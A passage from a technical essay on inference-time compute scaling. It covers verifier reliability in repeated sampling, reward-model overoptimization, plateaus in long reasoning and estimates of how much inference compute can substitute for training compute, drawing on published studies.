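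Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the hidden ones. For several models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time. These models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts if the original tests were the verifier.

Stroebl and colleagues report enough figures to calculate the limit for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They called a task easy if the model solved it at least half the time. Easy tasks made up 58% of the total, and p averaged 0.87 on them and 0.13 on the hard ones. The tests accepted every correct program (t = 1) and about a quarter of the wrong ones (f = 0.25). With these values, the formula gives a limit of 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones, or about 72% overall. One attempt gives 56%, and a perfect verifier would allow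 nearly 100%.

Continuing to sample can even do harm. The tasks still unsolved after a few attempts are mostly hard, and each further attempt at a hard task has a 13% chance of yielding a correct program and a 22% chance of yielding a wrong one that passes. The user therefore loses on average by continuing if an undetected bug costs more than about 0.6 times the value of a correct program. When Stroebl and colleagues set the cost of a bug at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free compute. At lower bug costs, the best number was much higher for some models.

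These figures come from old models and weak tests. The gap between strong and weak models came largely from tasks with poor tests, and a verifier that accepts a quarter of wrong programs could be much improved. The limit on resampling therefore applies to those tests, and better tests would raise it. The result also affects how to interpret coverage on programming benchmarks, because if the same tests are used to select and grade programs, every wrong program that passes counts as a success.

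### Picking the highest score

Essays, plans and most advice have no tests to pass, so the verifier is often a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. Under the accept-or-reject rule, extra attempts don't change how reliable an accepted answer is. With best-of-N, they can make the chosen answer less reliable, because the highest-scoring answer among thousands is often one that the reward model badly overrates.

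Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. People couldn't have judged enough answers, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and defined the true score. Its choices then served as training data for smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As the number of answers n grew, the true score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. The curve fitted

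R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here R is the gain in true score, and α and β are constants that depend on the scorer. The quantity d measures how far choosing the best of n answers shifts the model's output away from its usual answers. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. But d grows slowly with n, from 2.4 at n = 1,000 to 3.2 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger scorers and scorers trained on more comparisons gave better true scores. When a model five times larger wrote the answers, selection improved the true score less, and the score peaked at almost the same d.

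Ordinary noise in the scores can't fully explain the fall. If each score were the true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, choosing answers with higher scores would still raise the true quality, though by less than it raised the scores. For quality to fall, the scorer must make errors of another kind, such as very large ones on rare answers.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound that has this shape. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from a good answer is at most

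C/N + ε√N

where C is larger when the model rarely produces good answers and ε is the scorer's typical error. More attempts shrink C/N, because a good answer becomes more likely to be among them, but they also raise ε√N, because they give the scorer more chances to overrate a bad one. The bound alone doesn't prove that performance gets worse, but Huang and colleagues also constructed cases where it does.

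In experiments by Huang and colleagues, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, generated 8,192 answers to each question. On GSM8K, choosing with the weakest scorer lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with an ordinary answer, while the strongest raised it by 13.1%. Larger scorers weren't always better. On the harder MATH problems, a 3-billion-parameter scorer raised accuracy by 42% and a 7-billion-parameter one by 22%. Huang and colleagues also designed a selection rule that limits how strongly a high score can favour a rare answer. With the weakest scorer on GSM8K, the rule turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%, too small to distinguish from zero. The rule prevents most of the damage from a weak scorer, but it can't add information the scorer lacks.

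*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the useful number of attempts to the amount of data used to train the scorer. In its theoretical model, the gain can't exceed a constant times √min(K, log(1 + 2qM)), where K = d² is Gao's measure of selection effort, M is the number of human comparisons used to train the scorer, and q is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. K grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, so the useful number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to M.

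Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and scorers trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain did rise roughly as √log M, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest scorer. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

### Better verifiers

*Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) combined voting with verification by weighting each vote by a verifier's score. It tested this on two 1.5-billion-parameter models, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With eight or more attempts per problem, weighted voting beat both plain voting and best-of-N. An overrated answer that appears only once can win best-of-N, but it is much less likely to win a weighted vote against an answer that many attempts agree on.

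Weaver, another approach, combines several weak verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) fitted curves to its results. For an 8-billion-parameter model on college-level exam questions, the curves level off at about 72% for majority voting, 84% for Weaver and 99% for coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt. Part of the gap between Weaver and coverage comes from lucky guesses, because the questions are multiple choice and repeated guessing will eventually hit the right option. The fitted limits are also unreliable, since on another set of questions the same method gives majority voting a limit of 100%, above Weaver's 69%.

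Tools can lower f directly. A calculator or an interpreter can catch errors that a language model would miss when rereading its own working. *T1* (2025) has small models use tools to filter out wrong solutions. It also proves, for the simple case where half of all attempts are correct, that rejecting more wrong answers makes best-of-N more accurate at any N above one.

### Cheap checks and slow experiments

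Formal proof is the best case for repeated attempts. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so f, the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, is effectively zero and the ceiling on accuracy disappears. If the checker wrongly rejects some correct proofs, the model only needs more attempts. Finding a correct proof can still take a lot of compute when p, the chance that an attempt is correct, is tiny, and the formal statement may not match the claim the user had in mind. Ordinary programs are the next best case, but how reliably they can be checked depends on their tests.

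Many tasks in chemistry, biology and engineering have a reliable check too, but the check is a physical experiment that takes days or months. Suppose each experiment takes a week and a laboratory can run ten at a time, or 520 a year. A model with p = 0.001 might write 1,000 candidate designs in an afternoon, of which about one would work. Testing them all would take nearly two years.

A cheap but imperfect verifier is much more useful here than its 5% reliability suggests. With t = 1 and f = 0.02, it would cut the 1,000 candidates to about 21, which the laboratory could test in three weeks. The limit from the acceptance formula applies to a user who has to trust the first accepted answer, but this user can check the rest. This approach becomes impractical as p falls. At p = 10⁻⁶, the model needs about a million candidates to produce one that works. The same verifier would pass about 20,000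 of them, which would take 38 years to test, and more inference compute would only add candidates to test.

Coverage is therefore a reasonable measure for an attacker who can try each exploit on a private copy of the target and see immediately whether it works, but it overstates the value of the same attempts to someone who must build each candidate to test it.

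## Why longer reasoning stops helping

In serial scaling, the model corrects a single attempt as it goes, which seems to avoid the problem of choosing among many answers. This works very well on many problems, but the gains from longer reasoning also flatten. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study, found that models trained to reason at length did better on every task it covered, with diminishing returns as tasks became more complex.

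The remedy depends on why longer reasoning stopped helping. A model that lacks a fact needs a search tool or different training data. A model that found the right answer and then dropped it might have done better by stopping sooner.

### Facts the model never learned

A model without internet access can't work out an obscure chemist's birthday if the date wasn't in its training data, because the date doesn't follow from the other facts in that data.

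Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without tools, in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2% from thinking nearly three times as long. On FRAMES, where questions require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3–5% between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 models improved at first, but mainly because the smallest reasoning budgets had cut them off before they finished.

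Several models also gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer. GPT-5 mini's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose by over 15% as its reasoning grew from 300 tokens to 3,300. Most of the models were told to say "I don't know" unless they were sure, but some said it less often after longer reasoning. For gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA came from questions it had declined at lower effort. In one case it started with a tentative "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more thinking, but 93% of the errors it avoided on SimpleQA became refusals, not correct answers.

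Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit. Call the correct answer A, and let I be the amount of information about A, in bits, that training left in the model. Everything the model writes while it thinks comes from the model itself, so its final answer can't contain more than I bits about A. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

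For a birthday, m = 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. With I = 0, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. This bound is loose, because a model that can only guess will be wrong 99.7% of the time. If the model learned the month but not the day in training, it would be right about one time in 30, however long it reasoned.

The theorem also covers repeated attempts, but it applies only to the final answer chosen from them. A model that named all 365 dates would have perfect coverage but no way to tell which date was correct. Someone locked out of an account that asks for a date of birth could try the dates one by one, because the login page accepts only the correct one and so provides the missing information.

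A search tool does the same job on a larger scale. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions that require hard-to-find documents. With search, more inference raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and halved the rate of wrong answers. Without search, nearly twenty times more reasoning left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by over 10%. A plateau measured without search therefore doesn't reliably predict how the same model would perform with it.

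The proof assumes that the answer is arbitrary, like a birthday. Many factual questions have answers that aren't arbitrary, and more thinking can help with these because a model can sometimes derive the answer from other things it knows. For arbitrary facts, more training compute helps only if the training data contain the fact and the model retains it.

### Dropping a correct answer

A model that rechecks its work can repair a mistake, but it can also talk itself out of a correct answer. Suppose that at each recheck it corrects a wrong answer with probability b and abandons a right one with probability a. If these chances stay the same from one recheck to the next, the probability that its current answer is right moves towards

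b / (a + b)

With b = 10% and a = 2%, the limit is 83%. Accuracy rises towards that limit on a question the model first gets right 20% of the time, and falls towards it on one the model first gets right 99% of the time. On a harder question, where b might be 0.1%, the limit is about 5%. More rechecking can't change these limits, but training can raise them by making the model better at spotting real errors or less likely to flag errors that aren't there.

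Accuracy sometimes falls as reasoning gets longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce this effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest, a prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, and about 85–90% of the time when told to reason at length. When the distractions were code snippets, its accuracy fell to about 80%. As OpenAI's o3 reasoned longer, its accuracy held steady on the probability version and improved on the code version, so the effect depends on the model.

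In their written reasoning, the models fixed on the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer partway through, and then went back to the details. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, which correlated at 0.73 with actual grades, and more on sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. The problem largely went away when the prompt included examples of students with their grades.

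Some of the largest drops in the paper are harder to interpret because the models chose how long to think. In these experiments, Gema and colleagues took five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. When the fruit question contained five distractions, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% in the shorter responses to 30% in the longer ones. But a model may write more because it is already failing, and in that case cutting the response short wouldn't have helped. The experiments in which the researchers set the budget are therefore better evidence that longer reasoning does harm. On logic puzzles, all the leading models they examined did worse in their longer responses when the models chose the length. When the researchers set the budget, the results were mixed, and Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as the budget grew.

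Longer reasoning seems to lower accuracy only on some tasks. On GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew, which is why Gema and colleagues had to design new tasks. Even so, an evaluator can't assume that the largest reasoning budget gives the highest score.

Outside feedback should make correct answers easier to keep, because an agent that has run its program and seen it pass has a good reason not to rewrite it. AISI's tests of different compute budgets on seven benchmarks fit this explanation. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that compute helped most where agents could check their own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model levelled off within the standard budget.

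### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made the best-known claim that longer reasoning eventually stops helping, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning helped on puzzles of moderate size, but beyond a certain size accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left.

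Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the test itself had caused much of the collapse. The models had to write out every move, and the largest puzzles needed more moves than fit in the output limit. Another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the scoring counted these instances as failures. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program that solves a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

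The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable is correct, and those instances should be excluded. The output limit can explain only some of the other failures. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At around ten tokens per move, thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit of 64,000 in the Apple tests. But ten disks need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at around that size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in eleven moves.

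Small errors can account for some of what remains. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, will finish the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk tower about 36% of the time. With thirteen disks, its chance is 0.03%. This collapse looks sudden on a graph even though the model's skill at each move hasn't changed. It shows that the model can't carry out thousands of steps in text without a mistake, which doesn't mean that it can't reason.

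The model's ability to write the program is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise and the model may have memorised the code. But that ability matters a great deal for measuring capability, because a user who wants the puzzle solved can let the model run the program, which removes the limit.

The findings that hold up are narrower than the Apple paper's title suggests. These early 2025 models failed at some solvable puzzles whose solutions were short enough to write out, and they stopped using their budget as the puzzles got harder. A larger budget won't help a model that stops early, unless someone finds a way to make it continue.

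### Long histories that get in the way

Making a model continue causes problems of its own, as *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) showed. The researchers collected 496 long tasks in web search, programming, reasoning and tool use. Whenever an agent tried to finish, they replaced its final step with an instruction to keep going, until the accumulated text reached a set length. They tested five models this way at several lengths, starting from scratch each time.

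Most agents improved at first, then levelled off or got worse. On some tasks, certain agents got worse from the start. The text fitted within every model's context window, the maximum amount it can read at once. Li and colleagues think the growing history interferes with the agent's reasoning, and they found tasks that an agent solved with a short history but failed with a long one.

They also point out that agents vary from run to run, so an agent that starts again may take a different and worse route. This variation explains why single tasks flip between solved and unsolved, but it can't explain a fall in the average, because chance alone should turn about as many failures into successes as successes into failures. A real decline needs another cause, such as a cluttered history or the repeated orders to continue. Distinguishing a real decline from noise requires repeated runs and a statistical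 test, which Li and colleagues also provide.

Clutter can also come from sources other than the agent's own work. Li and colleagues gave each agent the tools for all the tasks instead of only those for the task at hand. GPT-5's average score fell from 60.9 to 47.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 48.4 to 45.0. Part of the drop occurred because it is hard to pick the right tool from a long list, and the extra tools sometimes helped with searches. Still, a model that loses almost a quarter of its score when given tools for other tasks will probably also struggle with hundreds of pages of its own failed attempts.

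The experiment is harsher than normal use because it forces agents to continue after they would have stopped. A sensible user would let them stop, or save the first answer and compare it with later ones. Better software can also keep the history short, as the summaries in AISI's long runs did. A plateau caused by a long history therefore depends on both the model and the software around it, and new software may raise the plateau without more training.

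### Skills missing from the training data

A model may lack a skill even when it has a clean history and all the facts it needs. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025), in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling*, studied a case simple enough to solve mathematically. A very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads examples in which each output is a weighted sum of several inputs, and it has to find the weights. In training, it answers in one step. At test time, it writes down a guess, then repeatedly reads it back and improves it, as a simple version of a chain of reasoning.

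In this model, a skill is a direction in which the inputs vary. If training and test tasks use the same set of skills in different proportions, and the test prompt contains plenty of examples, their update rule implies that each step multiplies the remaining error in a skill by

1 − λ/γ

Here λ is how strongly the test task uses the skill, and γ is how strongly the training tasks used it, plus a correction that shrinks as training prompts get longer.

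If λ is half of γ, the error halves with every step, and ten steps reduce it to a thousandth. If training stressed the skill far more than the test does, so that λ is only 1% of γ, ten steps leave 90% of the error. If training neglected the skill, so that λ is 2.5 times γ, each step multiplies the error by −1.5. The model then overshoots the answer by more each time, and after ten steps the error has grown 58-fold. Longer reasoning increases the error in this case because the model keeps applying a correction that it tuned on other tasks.

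When the test task matches the training tasks, more steps always help, but the number required depends on training. Javanmard and colleagues define a task's hardness, H, as the combined strength of all its skills divided by the strength of the weakest one. If each training prompt contained n examples, the error in the weakest skill shrinks at every step by a factor of

1 + n / (1 + H)

When H = 99, a model trained with 10 examples per prompt needs 73 steps to reduce the error to a thousandth, while one trained with 100 examples per prompt needs 10. More inference can therefore make up for fewer examples per prompt here, as long as training covered the right skills. Javanmard and colleagues conclude that the best training tasks for this purpose are varied, relevant and hard.

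Experiments with the larger network design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, reportedly support the theory. That design is still very different from a reasoning model that can change its approach halfway. The toy model repeats the same correction at every step, so it cannot detect that its guesses are getting worse. The result shows how longer reasoning can do harm when training left out a skill, but not how often this happens in practice.

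### Working for longer than in training

Training also determines the length of the tasks a model learns from, and a model trained only on short tasks may not use a large inference budget well. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman divides inference scaling into two kinds on this basis. In the first, a model improves with more compute per task only up to the most it used per task in training. In the second, which he calls compute extrapolation, it keeps improving past that point.

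The distinction applies to methods a model learns in training, such as reasoning at length or dividing work among several agents, but not to majority voting, which a user can add to any model after training.

Tillman first defines a reference point, N, for how much compute a model used per task in training. He sets N so that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that use at most N FLOP each. The exact percentage isn't important, he says, as long as almost all the learning happens below N. He doesn't use the largest amount for any single task because a developer might use 10¹⁷ FLOP on every task but one and 10²¹ on the last, and the model would learn very little about long work from that one task.

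N is a number of operations, but for a single model it is easier to picture in tokens. Suppose a model trains on a million tasks of 100,000 tokens each and 100 tasks of 10 million tokens each. The long tasks account for just under 1% of the tokens. If compute is proportional to tokens, N is 100,000 tokens, even though the model trained on a few tasks a hundred times longer.

Tillman describes what happens beyond N with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope measures how well the old trend holds up. To find it, one fits a curve f to the results below N and extends it to a larger budget C. The slope p is then the number that makes

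f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

equal to the performance measured at C. A slope of 1 means that the old trend continues unchanged, and a slope of 0 means that the extra compute has added nothing.

Suppose the model with N = 100,000 tokens scores 40% at a budget of 10,000 tokens and 50% at 100,000, a gain of 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. The table shows made-up results for larger budgets.

| Tokens per task | Multiple of N | Old trend extended | Measured score | Slope |
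|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 50% | 50% | – |
| 1 million | 10 | 60% | 56% | 0.6 |
| 2 million | 20 | 63% | 58% | 0.6 |
| 10 million | 100 | 70% | 58% | 0.4 |

The model gains 8 points beyond N before its score levels off at 2 million tokens, which is 20 times N, so its ceiling is 20. Above the ceiling, the slope keeps falling because the old trend keeps rising while the score stays flat. A model without compute extrapolation would have stayed at 50% from 100,000 tokens onwards. An evaluator who stopped at 100,000 tokens would have measured the non-extrapolating model's highest score correctly but underestimated the extrapolating model's by 8 points. Extending the old trend to 10 million tokens would have overestimated the extrapolating model's score by 12 points.

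Tillman thinks there is "pretty good evidence" that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving near N. He believes AI companies have begun to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects the ceiling and the slope to rise as models get better at managing long histories and working in groups. He suggests that in many cases the ceiling may be a thousand to a million times N, or that there may be no ceiling.

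Newer models seem to gain more from large budgets. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI agents, sees some reason to think that new models make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. The Decoder reports the same pattern in AISI's tests. However, Ruiloba Portilla's curves, which combine many models, flattened even in the latest release period.

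These results don't show that newer models extrapolate, because the same results would appear if developers had trained them on longer tasks. N would then have grown, and the models might still stop close to it. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing N, which outsiders rarely do because companies don't publish how they spread training compute across tasks.

Very large budgets don't settle the question either. AISI's models were still improving on cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, but a large company could probably afford to train a model on attempts that long, even though very long texts take more compute per token. For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10,000 problems, with eight attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt, would use 4 × 10¹² tokens. At the earlier estimate of ten operations per parameter per token, that is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP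 before counting the extra compute for long texts, less than half of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

A developer could clear up much of the uncertainty by giving evaluators N for the model they are testing. The evaluators could then run the model at N and ten times N to see whether the score still rises.

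## How much training compute inference can replace

A small model with a large inference budget can sometimes match a larger model that answers briefly. Researchers have tried to measure this tradeoff since 2021. Most find that replacing one order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute takes somewhat more than one OOM of inference compute, and that this holds only over a limited range.

### Curves of equal performance

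A graph can show inference compute per task on the horizontal axis and training compute on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Each point represents a model with a given amount of training, running on a given inference budget. Points with the same score form a curve of equal performance. The table lists points on one such curve, with made-up figures for a score of 70%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute per task (FLOP) | Exchange rate since the row above |
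|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 8 × 10¹³ | – |
| 10²⁵ | 10¹⁴ | about 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 3 × 10²³ | 10¹⁶ | about 0.5 |
| 2.5 × 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | about 0.1 |

The curve is shaped like a rounded L. In the middle rows it slopes, and the two kinds of compute substitute for each other. In the last row, ten times more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by only a sixth, so the curve is nearly parallel to the inference axis. In the top row, ten times more training compute reduces the inference compute needed by only a fifth, so the curve is nearly parallel to the training axis.

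The exchange rate is the steepness of the curve. A small step along the curve leaves the score unchanged, so what the model gains from more inference must equal what it loses from less training. That gives

exchange rate = gain from ten times more inference ÷ gain from ten times more training

If ten times more inference compute adds 6 percentage points and ten times more training compute adds 12, the rate is 0.5. As the gains from inference shrink, the rate falls towards zero. But a high rate can also mean that more training has stopped helping, as in the second row of the table.

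The span depends on when one considers the trade no longer worthwhile. Villalobos and Atkinson counted the part of the curve where, at the margin, saving one order of magnitude (OOM) of either kind of compute requires less than six OOMs of the other. By this standard, the span in the table runs from 10²⁵ down to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.5 OOMs. The cut-off is generous, since few companies would pay for 100,000 times more inference to avoid ten times more training. An attacker who can't train a large model at all might accept even worse terms.

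### Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates

"Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference" (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) was the first systematic account of the tradeoff between training and inference compute. Published before reasoning models, it fitted curves to published results for four techniques, with separate treatment of repeated sampling depending on whether answers are easy or hard to verify.

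| Technique | Largest span in training | Largest span in inference | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs | Language models |
| Pruning | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | Image models |
| Tree search | 1.6 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs | The board game Hex |
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs | Programming contests |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOMs | Programming contests |

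They also looked at chain of thought, in which a model writes out its working, but gave no span for it because they treated it as either on or off. Users of today's reasoning models can vary the length of the working, so researchers could now measure a span.

Developers use the first two techniques to reduce inference compute by using more training compute. They usually start from the Chinchilla rule, which gets the lowest prediction error for a given amount of training compute by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. A developer can "overtrain" a smaller model on far more text than that. According to the table, such a model can do the same work with a fifth of the inference compute if the developer uses about 16 times more training compute. It has a fifth of the parameters and trains on about 80 times more text. Inference compute can't fall much further, because more text can't reduce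 the part of the error that depends only on the number of parameters. Overtraining also can't save training compute, since a model that follows the Chinchilla rule already uses as little as possible for its prediction error.

Pruning deletes the weights closest to zero and retrains the rest. Removing 20% of the weights per round until a tenth are left multiplies training compute by about 4.5 and cuts inference compute tenfold. Both techniques matter to companies that serve millions of users, but they don't help somebody who wants more capability from a finished model. The rows on tree search and repeated sampling are the useful ones for that person.

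### Tree search in Hex

The tree search figures come from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied AlphaZero agents playing Hex. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Before each move, the agent searches possible continuations and runs its neural network on each position it examines. The number of positions can be changed after training, so it works as an inference budget.

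Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed by a factor of about 15, until the agent was examining only a single position. That is about 1.2 OOMs of inference compute per OOM of training compute. The two can substitute for each other because AlphaZero trains its network to predict the results of its own searches. A well-trained network can often pick a good move immediately where a weaker one needs to look several moves ahead.

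Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment, and found that the rate changes with the standard of play. Among weak agents, a little over 1.6 OOMs of inference replaced 1 OOM of training, while among strong agents, 1.1 OOMs of inference replaced 1.6 OOMs of training. The two 1.6 figures in the table come from different standards of play, so they don't imply a one-for-one exchange.

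Close to perfect play, extra inference compute can no longer replace training compute. An agent's strength is modeled as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for training compute and one for the number of positions searched. Because each curve levels off, the sum reaches its maximum only when both do, and more of one kind of compute can't make up for too little of the other. Larger networks alone stopped being enough at about 500 rating points below perfect play, where an agent would win roughly one game in twenty against a perfect opponent.

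Perfect play sets a maximum score in Hex, as 100% does on a benchmark, and the span vanishes because of this cap. Villalobos and Atkinson expect that, in general, spans stay about constant while models are far from perfect scores and shrink as models approach them.

### Repeated sampling and the six-OOM figure

For repeated sampling, Villalobos and Atkinson used results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that entered programming contests. When solutions are easy to verify, their figures measure coverage, the share of problems that at least one sampled program solves. When solutions are hard to verify, the system may submit only ten of its programs, so the results also depend on how well it chooses them.

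Where checking is hard, each order of magnitude (OOM) of extra inference compute replaces an average of 0.69 OOMs of training compute (1/1.45), compared with 0.5 (3/6) where checking is easy. But the tradeoff ends sooner where checking is hard, so a million times more inference compute (6 OOMs) could replace only 1 OOM of training there, compared with 3 where checking is easy. At a constant rate of 0.7, it would have replaced 4.2 OOMs in both cases.

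The figure of 6 OOMs is the least reliable in the table. Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated over twice the range of their data and had low confidence in the result. More importantly, the formula they fitted always reaches 100% given enough attempts, so it cannot show a ceiling below 100%. They found that coverage levelled off for Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, and they say the formula is invalid if AlphaCode's curve would also level off with more samples. For expensive verification, they used a formula that can level off below 100%, at a height that depends on training compute. The difference between a span of 1 OOM and one of 3 therefore comes partly from the choice of formula.

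### Why combined techniques add up to less than their sum

Combining two inference techniques adds less than the sum of their separate gains when both fix the same failures. Suppose a model fails 50 of 100 problems, 30 through careless slips and 20 because it lacks a fact. Rechecking its work fixes 80% of the slips, or 24 problems. A majority vote, used alone, would also fix 80% of them. If the two methods work independently, together they fix 96% of the slips, or about 29 problems, so the second method adds only about 5. Neither method fixes the 20 problems where the model lacks a fact. A search tool that supplies those facts could add its full benefit to either method.

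Villalobos and Atkinson make the same argument about their own techniques. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, and tree search and repeated sampling both query the model many times, so they doubt that the techniques in either pair combine well. They expect combinations to save 2 or 3 orders of magnitude of compute, and no more than 3 or 4 even if researchers find similar new techniques. They think savings of 6 or more orders of magnitude are possible on tasks where answers are easy to check.

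This is mostly a judgement. The only combination measured was tree search with different model sizes in Hex, where the joint span was close to the sum of their separate spans. Those two techniques should combine unusually well, because one changes the size of the network and the other changes how often the agent runs it.

Later writers have used the exchange rate between training and inference compute more than the range over which it holds. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), for example, takes Villalobos and Atkinson to mean that doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Their estimates support a rate near that over one or two orders of magnitude, but provide little evidence about what happens beyond that range.

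### An exchange rate from public benchmark scores

Ruiloba Portilla looked for the same tradeoff in recent models. He grouped public benchmark results into bands by training compute and by tokens written, and averaged the ten highest scores in each combination of bands. He then found how many tokens each training band needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. One band needed 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. He reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference per OOM of training, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson.

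The two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is 1.16 OOMs rather than 1.4. A difference of 1.4 OOMs would be a factor of 25.

Each token also takes more compute on a larger model, and he acknowledges that leaving this out makes his estimate less precise. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times more training compute has about 3.2 times more parameters, so each token takes about 3.2 times more compute. The smaller model would then use only 4.5 times more inference compute than the larger one, or 0.66 OOMs. Actual models can differ much less in size. The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models used nine times more training compute than the smaller one, but it uses only 1.4 times more active parameters per token. With that ratio, the smaller model would use about 1.0 OOM more inference compute. The same token counts therefore give an exchange rate from 0.7, as published,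 to 1.5, depending on the arithmetic and the assumed model sizes.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that the models differ in more than training compute, since newer ones also benefit from better data and methods. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini took 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, and that GPT-5.2 took about 5 million to reach the same score that December. This almost ninefold fall in eight months is not far from the 14-fold difference that Ruiloba Portilla attributes to training compute. GPT-5.2 may have had more training compute too, so better methods needn't explain all of the fall.

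The 14-fold difference could be too low or too high. If the models in the lower training band were newer, better methods helped them reach 70%, and older models in that band would have needed even more tokens. If they were older, the true difference is smaller.

Averaging the top ten results also distorts the curve, because cells with more results tend to get higher averages. Suppose the scores in every cell are normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 points. The top ten would average about 13 points above the mean in a cell with 40 results, but only about 3 points above it in a cell with 12. The curve would drop by 10 points between the two cells even if the extra tokens had no effect. The models also differ from cell to cell, so part of the rise along a curve probably comes from replacing ordinary models with reasoning models, which were trained differently.

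Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the data are sparse and that training compute is an estimate for most closed models. His figures are compatible with a rate near 1, but also with 0.7 or 1.5.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Scale or Reason?* by training models for the purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, training one version of each size on short answers and another on long reasoning. The same teacher model answered the same questions in both styles. On open-ended mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 55.4%, slightly above the 14-billion-parameter model trained on short answers. Its outputs were roughly seven times as long, so it used about 1.5 times as much inference compute as the larger model.

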